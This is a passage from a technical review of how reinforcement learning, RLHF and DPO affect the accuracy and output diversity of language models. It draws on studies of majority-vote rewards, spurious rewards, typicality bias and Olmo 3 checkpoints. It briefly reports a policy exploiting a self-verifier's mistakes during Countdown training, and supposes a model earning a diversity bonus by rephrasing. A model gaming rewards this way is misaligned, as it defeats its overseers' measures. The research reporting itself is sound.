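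This coefficient measures how easily a method can find the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the five-answer example, the two most likely answers are both wrong and together have probability 0.5, so the coefficient is only 2, and sharpening would be easy and harmful. The conclusion that good coverage leads to better answers therefore assumes that the most likely answers are good.

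Huang, Block and colleagues tested this assumption by drawing 50 answers per question and keeping the most likely one. This was more accurate than taking a random sample for every pair of model and task they tried, and more accurate than greedy decoding in many cases but not all. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on answers selected this way raised its accuracy on MATH by 19% relative to greedy decoding. The method hurt performance when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative. It also hurt GPT-3.5's performance on school maths problems, because the most likely answers were short and skipped the reasoning.

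### Early gains and later decline

Zuo and colleagues used test-time reinforcement learning to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. On AMC, another competition set, the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version's single answers ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote.

This could not have happened if every vote had kept its first winner, because single answers could at best have matched the original vote. Some winners must have changed from wrong to right, probably because training on one problem also changed the answers to others. The theorem assumes a stable winner, so it fits training on one problem better than training on a whole test set.

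Zuo and colleagues also offer an explanation they call the "lucky hit". On AIME, the vote initially picked the right label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched what a checker would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly earned 0.

The 92% figure overstates how good the signal is. Suppose 10 of 64 answers share one wrong result, 2 are right, and the other 52 are wrong in different ways. Those 52 correctly get zero, so 81% of the rewards match what a checker would give, but only the 10 answers that share a wrong result get a positive reward. A high share of correct zeros therefore can't by itself explain why the model learns to give right answers.

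Part of the gain may come from shorter answers. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, training shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so fewer were probably cut off after training. Accuracy rose by 45 points on these problems but by only 17 on the hardest ones. We would expect this difference if the model's most common answer is less often right on hard problems, although Zuo and colleagues didn't isolate that cause.

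He et al. followed training for longer and on more data, using about 17,000 problems and voting among eight answers. At first the model did as well as one trained on the true answers, or slightly better. Its agreement with itself then kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its entropy also fell faster than with true answers. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the decline by only about 40 steps.

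Training failed sooner when the vote was taken over larger groups of answers. It failed within 180 steps with groups of 32 and within 220 with groups of 16, but lasted through a full pass over the data with groups of 8. Larger groups make the winning answer more consistent, so the model converges on it faster, even when it is wrong. When a checker provides the reward instead, larger groups reduce the accidental loss of correct answers.

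He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases its greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Accuracy on other problems declined within 600 steps when the model trained on 512 or more problems, but not when it trained on 32 or 128. Accuracy on AIME and AMC improved even when the vote was wrong on almost all of 32 training problems. The model still converged on a single answer to each of those 32 problems, usually a wrong one. He and colleagues say this model avoided collapse because it kept its general ability, so by "collapse" they mean a loss of accuracy rather than of variety.

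How long training runs before it fails depends strongly on the starting model. With majority voting, a Llama base model had failed by step 40 and a Qwen2.5 base model by step 200, while a Qwen model already fine-tuned on long reasoning stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers. He and colleagues propose using the failure step as a low-compute test of whether a model is worth training, though seven models is a small sample for such a rule.

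### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| 1 for matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
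| 1 or 0 at random | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting the final answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The gains depended on the model family. Rewards for wrong answers and for formatting also helped general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but spurious rewards usually left Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made them worse. Shao and colleagues saw a similar difference between families when they retested test-time reinforcement learning, although Zuo and colleagues had reported clear gains for Llama models.

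Much of the Qwen result comes from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, which it had no means of running. Those solutions were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards narrowed the policy towards this method, raising the share of solutions with code to more than 90%, and accuracy rose because the method worked better for this model. Forcing every solution to open with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy by 15 points without any training, but cut the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B almost in half.

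When trained with true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code more often at first, then less often as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Random rewards can't produce that later shift away from code.

It is less clear why random rewards favour any habit, since they are as likely to raise a text's probability as to lower it, and the average advantage is therefore zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. If a single update can change a token's probability by at most 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4% before clipping stops the increase, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. When they removed clipping, the steady gains disappeared, and some runs improved while others got worse by chance.

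Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping lowers entropy but calculate that the bias it introduces is too small to teach the model anything useful. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and they argue that lower entropy doesn't by itself improve accuracy. Both groups expect random rewards with clipping to narrow the policy, but they disagree about whether this narrowing explains the higher scores.

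Another explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that training then brings out memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training cutoff, fit this explanation. True rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

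The starting score is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the debate, gives the disputed model's proper baseline as 64.3%, not 49.4%. From that baseline, random rewards added about 6 points, true rewards added about 14, and the format reward added nothing. This makes the random-reward result much less surprising, but it doesn't explain the shift towards code.

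### What a checker can do that a vote cannot

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a maths problem, of which 1 is correct, 6 share the same wrong number, and 9 are scattered. GRPO gives these answers the following advantages.

| | Correct answer | Each of the 6 popular wrong answers | Each scattered wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Majority vote | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

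When a checker assigns the reward, training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly than anything else in its group, but when the reward comes from a majority vote, training discourages that answer as much as any scattered mistake. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16, so a checker can regularly reinforce it, but it will almost never win a vote. Reinforcing rare correct answers is how ordinary RLVR can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model had rarely or never solved.

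The difference is even greater when a problem has several right answers. A checker rewards every valid graph colouring equally, but a vote rewards only one and treats the others as errors, which trains the model to stop producing them.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from outside the vote by checking answers with a tool, so a popular wrong answer doesn't necessarily become the label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong, which avoids some bad labels but can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently.

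He and colleagues had the model check its own answers to Countdown puzzles, where verifying a calculation is much easier than finding one. This worked far better than the trajectory-level entropy reward. Accuracy kept rising, although the policy exploited the verifier's mistakes for a time around step 200. The score still came from the model, but it depended on whether the calculation reached the target rather than on how often the model produced it, so a rare solution could earn a high reward.

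If all 16 answers give the same wrong number, GRPO makes no change, whether the reward comes from a true checker or a vote. Switching from a vote to a checker after the model has settled on a wrong answer therefore helps only if the model still occasionally produces a different one.

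## What does human preference data add, and does it narrow outputs further?

An automatic checker can reward a rare good answer only if a program can recognise it as good, which rules out tasks like replying to an angry colleague. People can still compare answers to these tasks, and training on their comparisons can bring out good answers that the base model rarely gave. But people also rank answers that are all acceptable, which can make the model favour one style of good answer over the rest.

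An invented example shows both effects. The base model writes a usable reply 1% of the time, and half of those replies are warm and half brisk. Raters prefer a brisk reply to an unusable one 95% of the time, and a warm reply to a brisk one 55% of the time. If the reward model reproduces these preference rates, the penalised objective has the following optimum.

| | Chance of a usable reply | Warm replies as a share of usable ones |
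|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 18% | 55% |
| β = 0.3 | 99.6% | 66% |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.99% | 88% |
| β = 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In this example, lowering β to 0.3 removes nearly all the unusable replies while keeping both styles common. Lowering it further barely improves quality but makes brisk replies rare. If all usable replies had earned the same reward, the two styles would have stayed at 50/50.

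### The dispute over text-davinci-002

People suspected that human feedback narrows language models' outputs before anyone had tested the idea carefully. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies each time, saying that there is no one answer. Editing the middle of such a reply often left its ending almost unchanged. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before other sensible answers appeared.

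The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the collapse to RLHF. The post now opens with a correction, because several credible sources told its author that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post from the same company as the first, reports that OpenAI instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. People still provided the ratings, so human judgement may have contributed, but the correction suggests that a model can develop this kind of fixation without being trained directly with reinforcement learning.

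The later post repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and its answers did not concentrate on 97. Across several prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. The post suggests that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, may have kept the RLHF model close to its starting point.

These tests covered only a handful of prompts. The post also cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published after the experiments, as a counterexample. The report showed an RLHF model that was less well calibrated than its base model and gave lower-entropy predictions.

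A reader of the post also objected that next-token entropy can miss repetition in longer texts. The reader cited an OpenAI model trained so long on a reward for positive sentiment that all its stories ended up at a wedding party. Such a model might have about the same next-token entropy as any other and still tell only one kind of story. Next-token entropy is a reasonable measure for a random number, where one token is the whole answer, but not for a story or poem. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the next token from variety across whole texts and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

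### Supervised and RLHF models compared

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model, on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained the resulting supervised model with RLHF, using PPO, about 64,000 human comparisons and a β of 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the supervised model and 16 from the RLHF model, and measured how much each set varied in wording, meaning and logic (whether sentences from different summaries contradicted each other).

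After RLHF, a model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, but their logical variety did not change meaningfully. Kirk and colleagues also pooled one summary from each post to see whether the model wrote the same way regardless of subject. The RLHF model was again less varied on some measures, but the difference was much smaller.

A third system, best-of-16 sampling, helps to locate the cause. The supervised model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one, with no further training. When Kirk and colleagues pooled the chosen summaries across posts, the wording and meaning were at least as varied as in the supervised model's summaries. They conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the RLHF model's uniformity across posts. That conclusion is reasonable, but the two methods also differ in how strongly they select. Best-of-16 can make a summary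 at most 16 times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit, so stronger selection with the same reward model might have produced the same uniformity.

The study uses the supervised model as its baseline, so it measures what RLHF adds to earlier fine-tuning, not the total change from the base model. It also measures variety over all summaries, good and bad, so some of the lost variety may have been mistakes. Logical variety did not change, however, so there is no sign of a large drop in contradictions.

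Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and generalisation, meaning how well a model handles inputs unlike its training data, but their evidence of lost variety and their best evidence of better generalisation come from different tasks. In summarisation, the RLHF model's outputs were less varied than the supervised model's, but GPT-4 judged them better, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which neither model had trained on. However, both models lost about the same amount of quality when they moved to news. RLHF had a clear advantage in handling unfamiliar inputs only when the task was to follow instructions with several linked steps. Initial experiments on instruction-following showed no meaningful loss of variety, though the measures may have been unsuitable there because they were designed for short texts.

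When Kirk and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 1, a stronger penalty made the summaries both worse and less varied. This is the most puzzling result, because a stronger penalty should in theory have kept them closer to the more varied supervised model. The trained policies were therefore probably some way from their optimum, so a calculation like the one for the angry colleague is a poor guide to how these runs would respond to a change in β.

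### Do raters prefer familiar text?

The ranking in the email example could favour either style, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human rankings consistently favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and cite findings from psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and judge easily processed text to be truer and better.

To model the bias, they split the reward for an answer y into parts:

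r(y) = true quality of y + α log π₀(y) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

Here π₀ is the base model, whose probability for a text stands for the text's familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the optimum, each answer's base probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). The second part of the reward contributes a factor of exp(α log π₀(y)/β), which equals π₀(y)^(α/β). The third part cancels, leaving

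g(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of y/β)

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the power affects their relative probability. The power sharpens the base model's distribution as a confidence reward does, and setting α = 1 gives exactly the formula for a reward equal to the base model's log-probability.

Suppose a base model tells two equally good jokes in a ratio of 60 to 40. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. The ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, so the model now tells the first joke 92% of the time. Without the bias, the split would have stayed at 60/40. The bias has no effect on jokes that were equally likely in the base model, because it can only enlarge an existing imbalance.

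Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using probabilities from GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42–47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

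They also checked four other preference datasets against five smaller base models. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so greater accuracy could explain why an answer was both preferred and more probable.

### Does the correlation establish the cause?

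The derivation shows that typicality bias would narrow a model's outputs, and the data show that raters often choose the more probable text. *Verbalized Sampling* goes further in its version for the ICML machine-learning conference, which says that the bias plays "a central role in mode collapse". The evidence for this claim has several gaps.

One problem is that the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the regression uses the average per token. If two answers are each 100 tokens long, the difference in their averages is a hundredth of the difference in their totals, so an estimate of 0.57 for the average corresponds to an α of only 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06 instead of 6.7, and a 60/40 split becomes about 61/39. An exponent of 6.7 would require a β of 0.001. Anthropic's early RLHF work did use that value, so strong sharpening is still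 possible, but it doesn't follow from the estimate at ordinary values of β.

Quality is another problem, because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be easier to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so a fair test of taste has to compare texts of equal quality. Matching answers on correctness only partly achieves this. Length could also mislead. Later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict, so longer answers tend to be more predictable per token on average, and raters may prefer them because they contain more information.

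The tendency also appears when a model does the judging. In UltraFeedback, one of the four extra datasets, GPT-4 preferred the more probable answer in about 58–60% of pairs. Human raters did so in only about 52–56% of pairs in OpenAI's summarisation data. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 is more biased than people, but replacing human raters with a model would not necessarily remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* adds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely shifts its preferences as a judge towards predictable writing.

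If typicality were the main cause of collapse, a tuned model's most likely answer should usually be its base model's most likely answer too. But *Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that text-davinci-002's most likely answers to requests for a random number looked unrelated to davinci's. This is weak evidence against the theory, because OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and because readers of the later post pointed out that its base was actually code-davinci-002.

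A direct test would train two policies from the same starting point, one on ordinary comparisons and one on comparisons with the preference for familiar text removed. If only the first policy narrowed, typicality bias would be the cause. The regression makes it likely that preference rewards favour familiar text, but it doesn't show how much of the narrowing in trained models this explains.

### How similar are the answers of tuned models?

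*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest measurements of sameness in open-ended writing. The researchers took 100 requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. Average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same nine words, starting with "Empower Your Journey".

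To interpret these figures, we need to know how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. Even a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief share a topic, length and tone. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using responses from the original study. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The responses are therefore more alike than a shared request alone would explain, but less so than the raw scores suggest.

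Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 more recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, versus 90.2% in the original study. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Averaged over all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that could be sorted by idea.

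Even the river metaphor for time may not be a sign of collapse, since people have used it since antiquity and a model that copied human writers faithfully would often use it too. Neither study has a set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows why such a comparison matters. It measures models against a target distribution and finds that their outputs can be more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

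These measurements also don't isolate the effect of preference data, since they cover finished models that went through many stages of training. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as possible sources and leave the question open. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that did separate the stages and found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while DPO reduced it. After alignment, the answers to 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA all had the same meaning. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, so on many of its questions agreement may mean only that the model has become reliably truthful.

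Jiang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the scores that guide training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs, then compared these with scores from six reward models. The scores followed human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which breaks ties between those answers.

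The conclusion is plausible, but a weaker correlation is poor evidence for it. Correlations nearly always fall when researchers keep only similar cases. For example, height predicts weight much less well among adults who are all about 170 cm tall than among all adults, even if the scales are equally accurate. It would be more useful to measure the typical gap, in units of β, between the scores of two answers that people rate equally.

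### One score for many raters

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, whoever is reading it. Suppose 70% of raters like short answers and 30% like long ones, and each rater picks the kind they like 90% of the time. Short answers then win 66% of comparisons. A group of identical raters who each choose the short answer 66% of the time would produce the same percentage. If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, no one can tell from that percentage whether the raters are divided or share a mild preference.

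The reward model therefore gives the same scores in both cases, and training on them produces the same policy. If the base model writes both kinds of answer equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives a short answer 99.9% of the time. That suits the identical raters fairly well. In the divided population, the three people in ten who consistently prefer the other kind almost never get it. Xiao and colleagues call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse."

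Pooling preferences can even select an answer that nobody likes best. Imagine three equal groups of readers. One group likes rhymed ballads best, one free verse and one haiku, and all three rank greeting-card verse second. Greeting-card verse beats each of the other styles in two thirds of comparisons, because it loses only among the readers who like that style best. The other three styles tie with one another if each group splits evenly between its two least favorite styles. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these results exactly, with greeting-card verse scoring log 2, or about 0.69, above the others. If all four styles start out equally likely, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces greeting-card verse 99.7% of the time.

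The bland result in this example comes from pooling raters' different tastes, even though no rater is biased towards familiar text. A reader of Conjecture's later post made a similar complaint, that text-davinci-003 wrote only greeting-card poems while text-davinci-002 readily changed topic and form. One person's impression can't show that pooling was responsible, and raters who found rhyme easier to judge could have had the same effect.

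When opinion is almost evenly divided, chance also has a large influence on which answer wins. Jiang and colleagues note that existing datasets typically have only a few judgements per item, such as three. If 52% of people prefer one answer, a majority of three random raters will pick the other 47% of the time. A majority of 25 will still do so about 42% of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative writing, calls a majority vote at near-chance agreement a "fragile artifact" of the particular raters.

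### Would other raters or other questions help?

Recruiting more varied raters makes the shares more accurate, and it can change which answer wins if the first group was unrepresentative. It doesn't change how training uses the shares. Suppose 30% of the public holds a view but only 5% of raters support it, and a more representative group corrects this. With an even base model and β = 1, the share of answers that express the view rises from 5% to 30%. At β = 0.1, it rises from almost zero to 0.02%. More comparisons of the same kind don't help either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that the effects of shared bias and of disagreement persist as the dataset grows, because extra data removes only random error.

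Recording who made each choice would help more. Developers could then fit separate scores for different groups of raters and train the policy to answer according to the reader's taste. In the poetry example, the model as a whole would keep three styles, though each reader would still get their favourite almost every time.

The options raters are given also matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that forcing them to choose hides real uncertainty. It recommends letting raters say they are unsure. If they could also mark two answers as equally good, and the reward model learned to score such answers equally, the optimum would leave the answers' relative probabilities unchanged, as it does when a checker gives two answers the same reward. With a small β, though, the scores would have to match very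 closely for this to hold.

None of these changes makes repetition costly, because the reward model still scores each answer on its own. Developers could instead ask raters to judge small sets of answers. Suppose joke A is worth 0.1 more than joke B, and raters give a set of two jokes the average value of its jokes, plus 0.2 if the jokes differ. If the model tells A with probability x, the expected score is the value of B plus

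0.1x + 0.2 × 2x(1 − x)

This is highest at x = 0.625, so the best policy tells A five times out of eight and B three times out of eight, even without a KL penalty. With ordinary scores and no penalty, the best policy would always tell A.

However, the bonus has to be more than 0.05. Otherwise, always telling joke A is still the best policy. Raters also have to agree on what counts as a different joke. If they gave the bonus for new wording alone, the model could earn it by rephrasing joke A.

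## What do comparisons on the same base model show?

Kirk and colleagues' summarisation study and the ModeBench experiments both found narrowing, but they used different base models, tasks and measures, so comparing their results can't show which kind of reward narrows a model more. A fairer comparison starts from a single base model. In the largest such comparison so far, models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety, while models that also learned from example answers and preference pairs lost about two thirds of it. These results seem to show that automatic checkers narrow a model less, but most of the models that kept their variety had barely improved on the base model. One did improve a lot at programming, and its correct programs were about as uniform as those from a fully trained model.

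### Three routes from Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. One is the base model. Three come from the Think route, which produces a model that reasons at length before answering, and three from the Instruct route, which produces a model that answers directly. Both routes consist of supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, were made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

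The researchers gave every version 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average embedding distance between them. The table shows how much diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
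|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

In the Think route, the model lost the most diversity during imitation, before it was trained on any preference pairs or rewards. The 2.3 million examples it imitated came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this made the examples too alike.

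The Instruct route offers some support for this. Its fine-tuning started from the Think model that had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and this second round of imitation raised that to 62%. The Instruct examples came from more sources, but they also left out the long reasoning, so the number of sources is only one possible explanation.

The two routes also differ in the form of their answers, and the Think models' long reasoning might itself narrow their final answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning. On GSM8K's school maths problems, diversity stayed at about 0.05 while accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. They conclude that skipping the reasoning doesn't restore diversity on any task, but in their results for summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323. Those summaries also got much worse, beating a reference summary 13%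 of the time instead of 38%, so the extra variety was probably of little use.

### Exceptions to the averages

In the Instruct route, DPO reduced diversity by 23% on average, but the results varied widely by task. It removed 63% of the base model's diversity on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program will output, and 53% on one set of news summaries. It removed 5% or less on three other tasks, and on GSM8K it increased diversity by 21%.

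Reinforcement learning then reduced diversity on GSM8K by 37%, by far the largest loss from that stage in either route. The loss was larger than the gain from DPO. Diversity among the correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074 while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so fewer mistakes can't explain the drop. This fits the ModeBench finding that RLVR concentrates probability on some of the correct answers. But vocabulary also became less varied, so some of the lost diversity may have been in wording rather than method.

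In the Think route, reinforcement learning slightly increased diversity on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the model was rediscovering kinds of answer that earlier stages had suppressed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, overall diversity rose by 9% of the base level, but diversity among the correct programs did not increase on two measures designed for code. This makes it more likely that the model produced slight variations on existing solutions than new ones.

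### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones?

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check, so Karouzos and colleagues could also measure diversity among correct answers alone. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the drop in diversity among correct answers by the drop in diversity among all answers.

| Task | Accuracy | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers | Share of the drop that remains |
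|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 45% → 82% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 48% → 71% | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 52% → 80% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (Python problems) | 19% → 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 23% → 43% | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 18% → 81% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

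On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On the other tasks, most of the drop remains when we count only correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues' own estimates of how much of the drop remains are similar for most tasks, but their 38% for MBPP is hard to reconcile with their published diversity figures.

These shares are rough because, as with the ModeBench measure, the correct-answer figure includes only prompts that the model answered correctly at least twice. The base model's average therefore covers fewer and probably easier prompts.

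### Did the RL-Zero models change enough to narrow?

The 93% figure is not enough to show that RLVR preserves variety and preference training destroys it. Training may have hardly changed the RL-Zero models, in which case they would keep their variety whatever the reward. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge model preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time.

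The clearest exception is on HumanEval, where one RL-Zero model, Code 3.1, solved far more problems than the base model. Code 3.1 had trained on programming for longer than the other RL-Zero models.

| HumanEval | Base model | RL-Zero-Code 3.1 | Final Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18% | 67% | 81% |
| Diversity of all answers | 0.411 | 0.439 | 0.093 |
| Diversity of correct answers | 0.123 | 0.071 | 0.091 |
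| Same, with an embedding made for code | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.142 |
| Structural difference between correct programs | 0.590 | 0.576 | 0.593 |

Code 3.1's answers overall are more varied than the base model's and almost five times as varied as the Instruct model's. The extra variety comes from incorrect answers, since its correct programs are slightly less varied than the Instruct model's on all three measures.

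This result comes from one model on one task, and some of the model's improvement may be in how it formats its answers rather than in programming skill. In a second scoring of HumanEval in the same study, the base model gets only 1.6%, although it solves 24% of the similar problems in MBPP. Still, this is the study's best test of what happens when direct reinforcement learning works, and there is no sign in it that correct answers stay more varied than after preference training.

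The evidence from open-ended requests is weaker. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, a judge preferred the RL-Zero-General model's answers to the base model's 77% of the time. By one measure, the RL-Zero-General model's answers were about half as diverse, but by another, the Vendi score, diversity fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure.

### Which rewards did these models receive?

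The RL-Zero models are named after the subjects they trained on: Math, Code, IF (instruction following) and General. Math and Code also have longer-trained versions. *Olmo 3* describes the rewards used in the Think and Instruct routes. A maths answer gets 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. For code, the developers tried both a reward given only when every test passes and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. An instruction-following answer gets 1 only if it meets every stated constraint. For general chat, a Qwen model scores each answer between 0 and 1.

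Karouzos and colleagues don't specify the General model's reward. If the RL-Zero models used the same rules, the General model learned at least partly from a judge's graded scores, not just from a checker.

They argue that the type of reward predicts how much diversity a model keeps, because the instruction-following (IF) model kept 99% of its diversity and the Code model kept 88%. They attribute the difference to the pass-or-fail rewards used for code. But the instruction-following reward is also pass-or-fail, and the IF model's lead depends largely on CRUXEval, where its diversity doubled. Without that task, the IF model kept about 93% and the Code model about 89%.

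They also suggest that removing the KL penalty, as RL-Zero did, may help preserve variety. But removing it can't be enough, because the reinforcement learning stages of the Think and Instruct routes had no penalty either, and one of them caused the large loss of variety on GSM8K.

### Why the stages don't isolate human preferences

The DPO stages provide little evidence about human taste because models produced most of the data. The Think route used only the pairs of answers from stronger and weaker Qwen models, and the Instruct route added pairs that a GPT model had judged. Any narrowing could come from learning to write like the preferred model, from the DPO method, or from the judge's preferences.

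DPO also had effects that a diversity score can miss. *Olmo 3* reports that the Think model had lower entropy after DPO but solved more AIME problems, even with 32 attempts at each.

The reinforcement learning stage used a judge model as well as checkers. The judge scored answers to general chat prompts, which made up about 20% of the prompts in the Think route and 29% in the Instruct route. The routes also used different numbers of prompts, about 105,000 for Think and 172,000 for Instruct. So even a direct comparison between their last stages doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

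The order of the stages also matters. In the Think route, DPO removed only 4% of the base model's diversity, but only 38% remained before DPO. As a share of the diversity remaining before each stage, DPO removed about 11% in the Think route and 37% in the Instruct route, where reinforcement learning then removed about 13%. We can't tell whether reinforcement learning would have removed more if it had come first.

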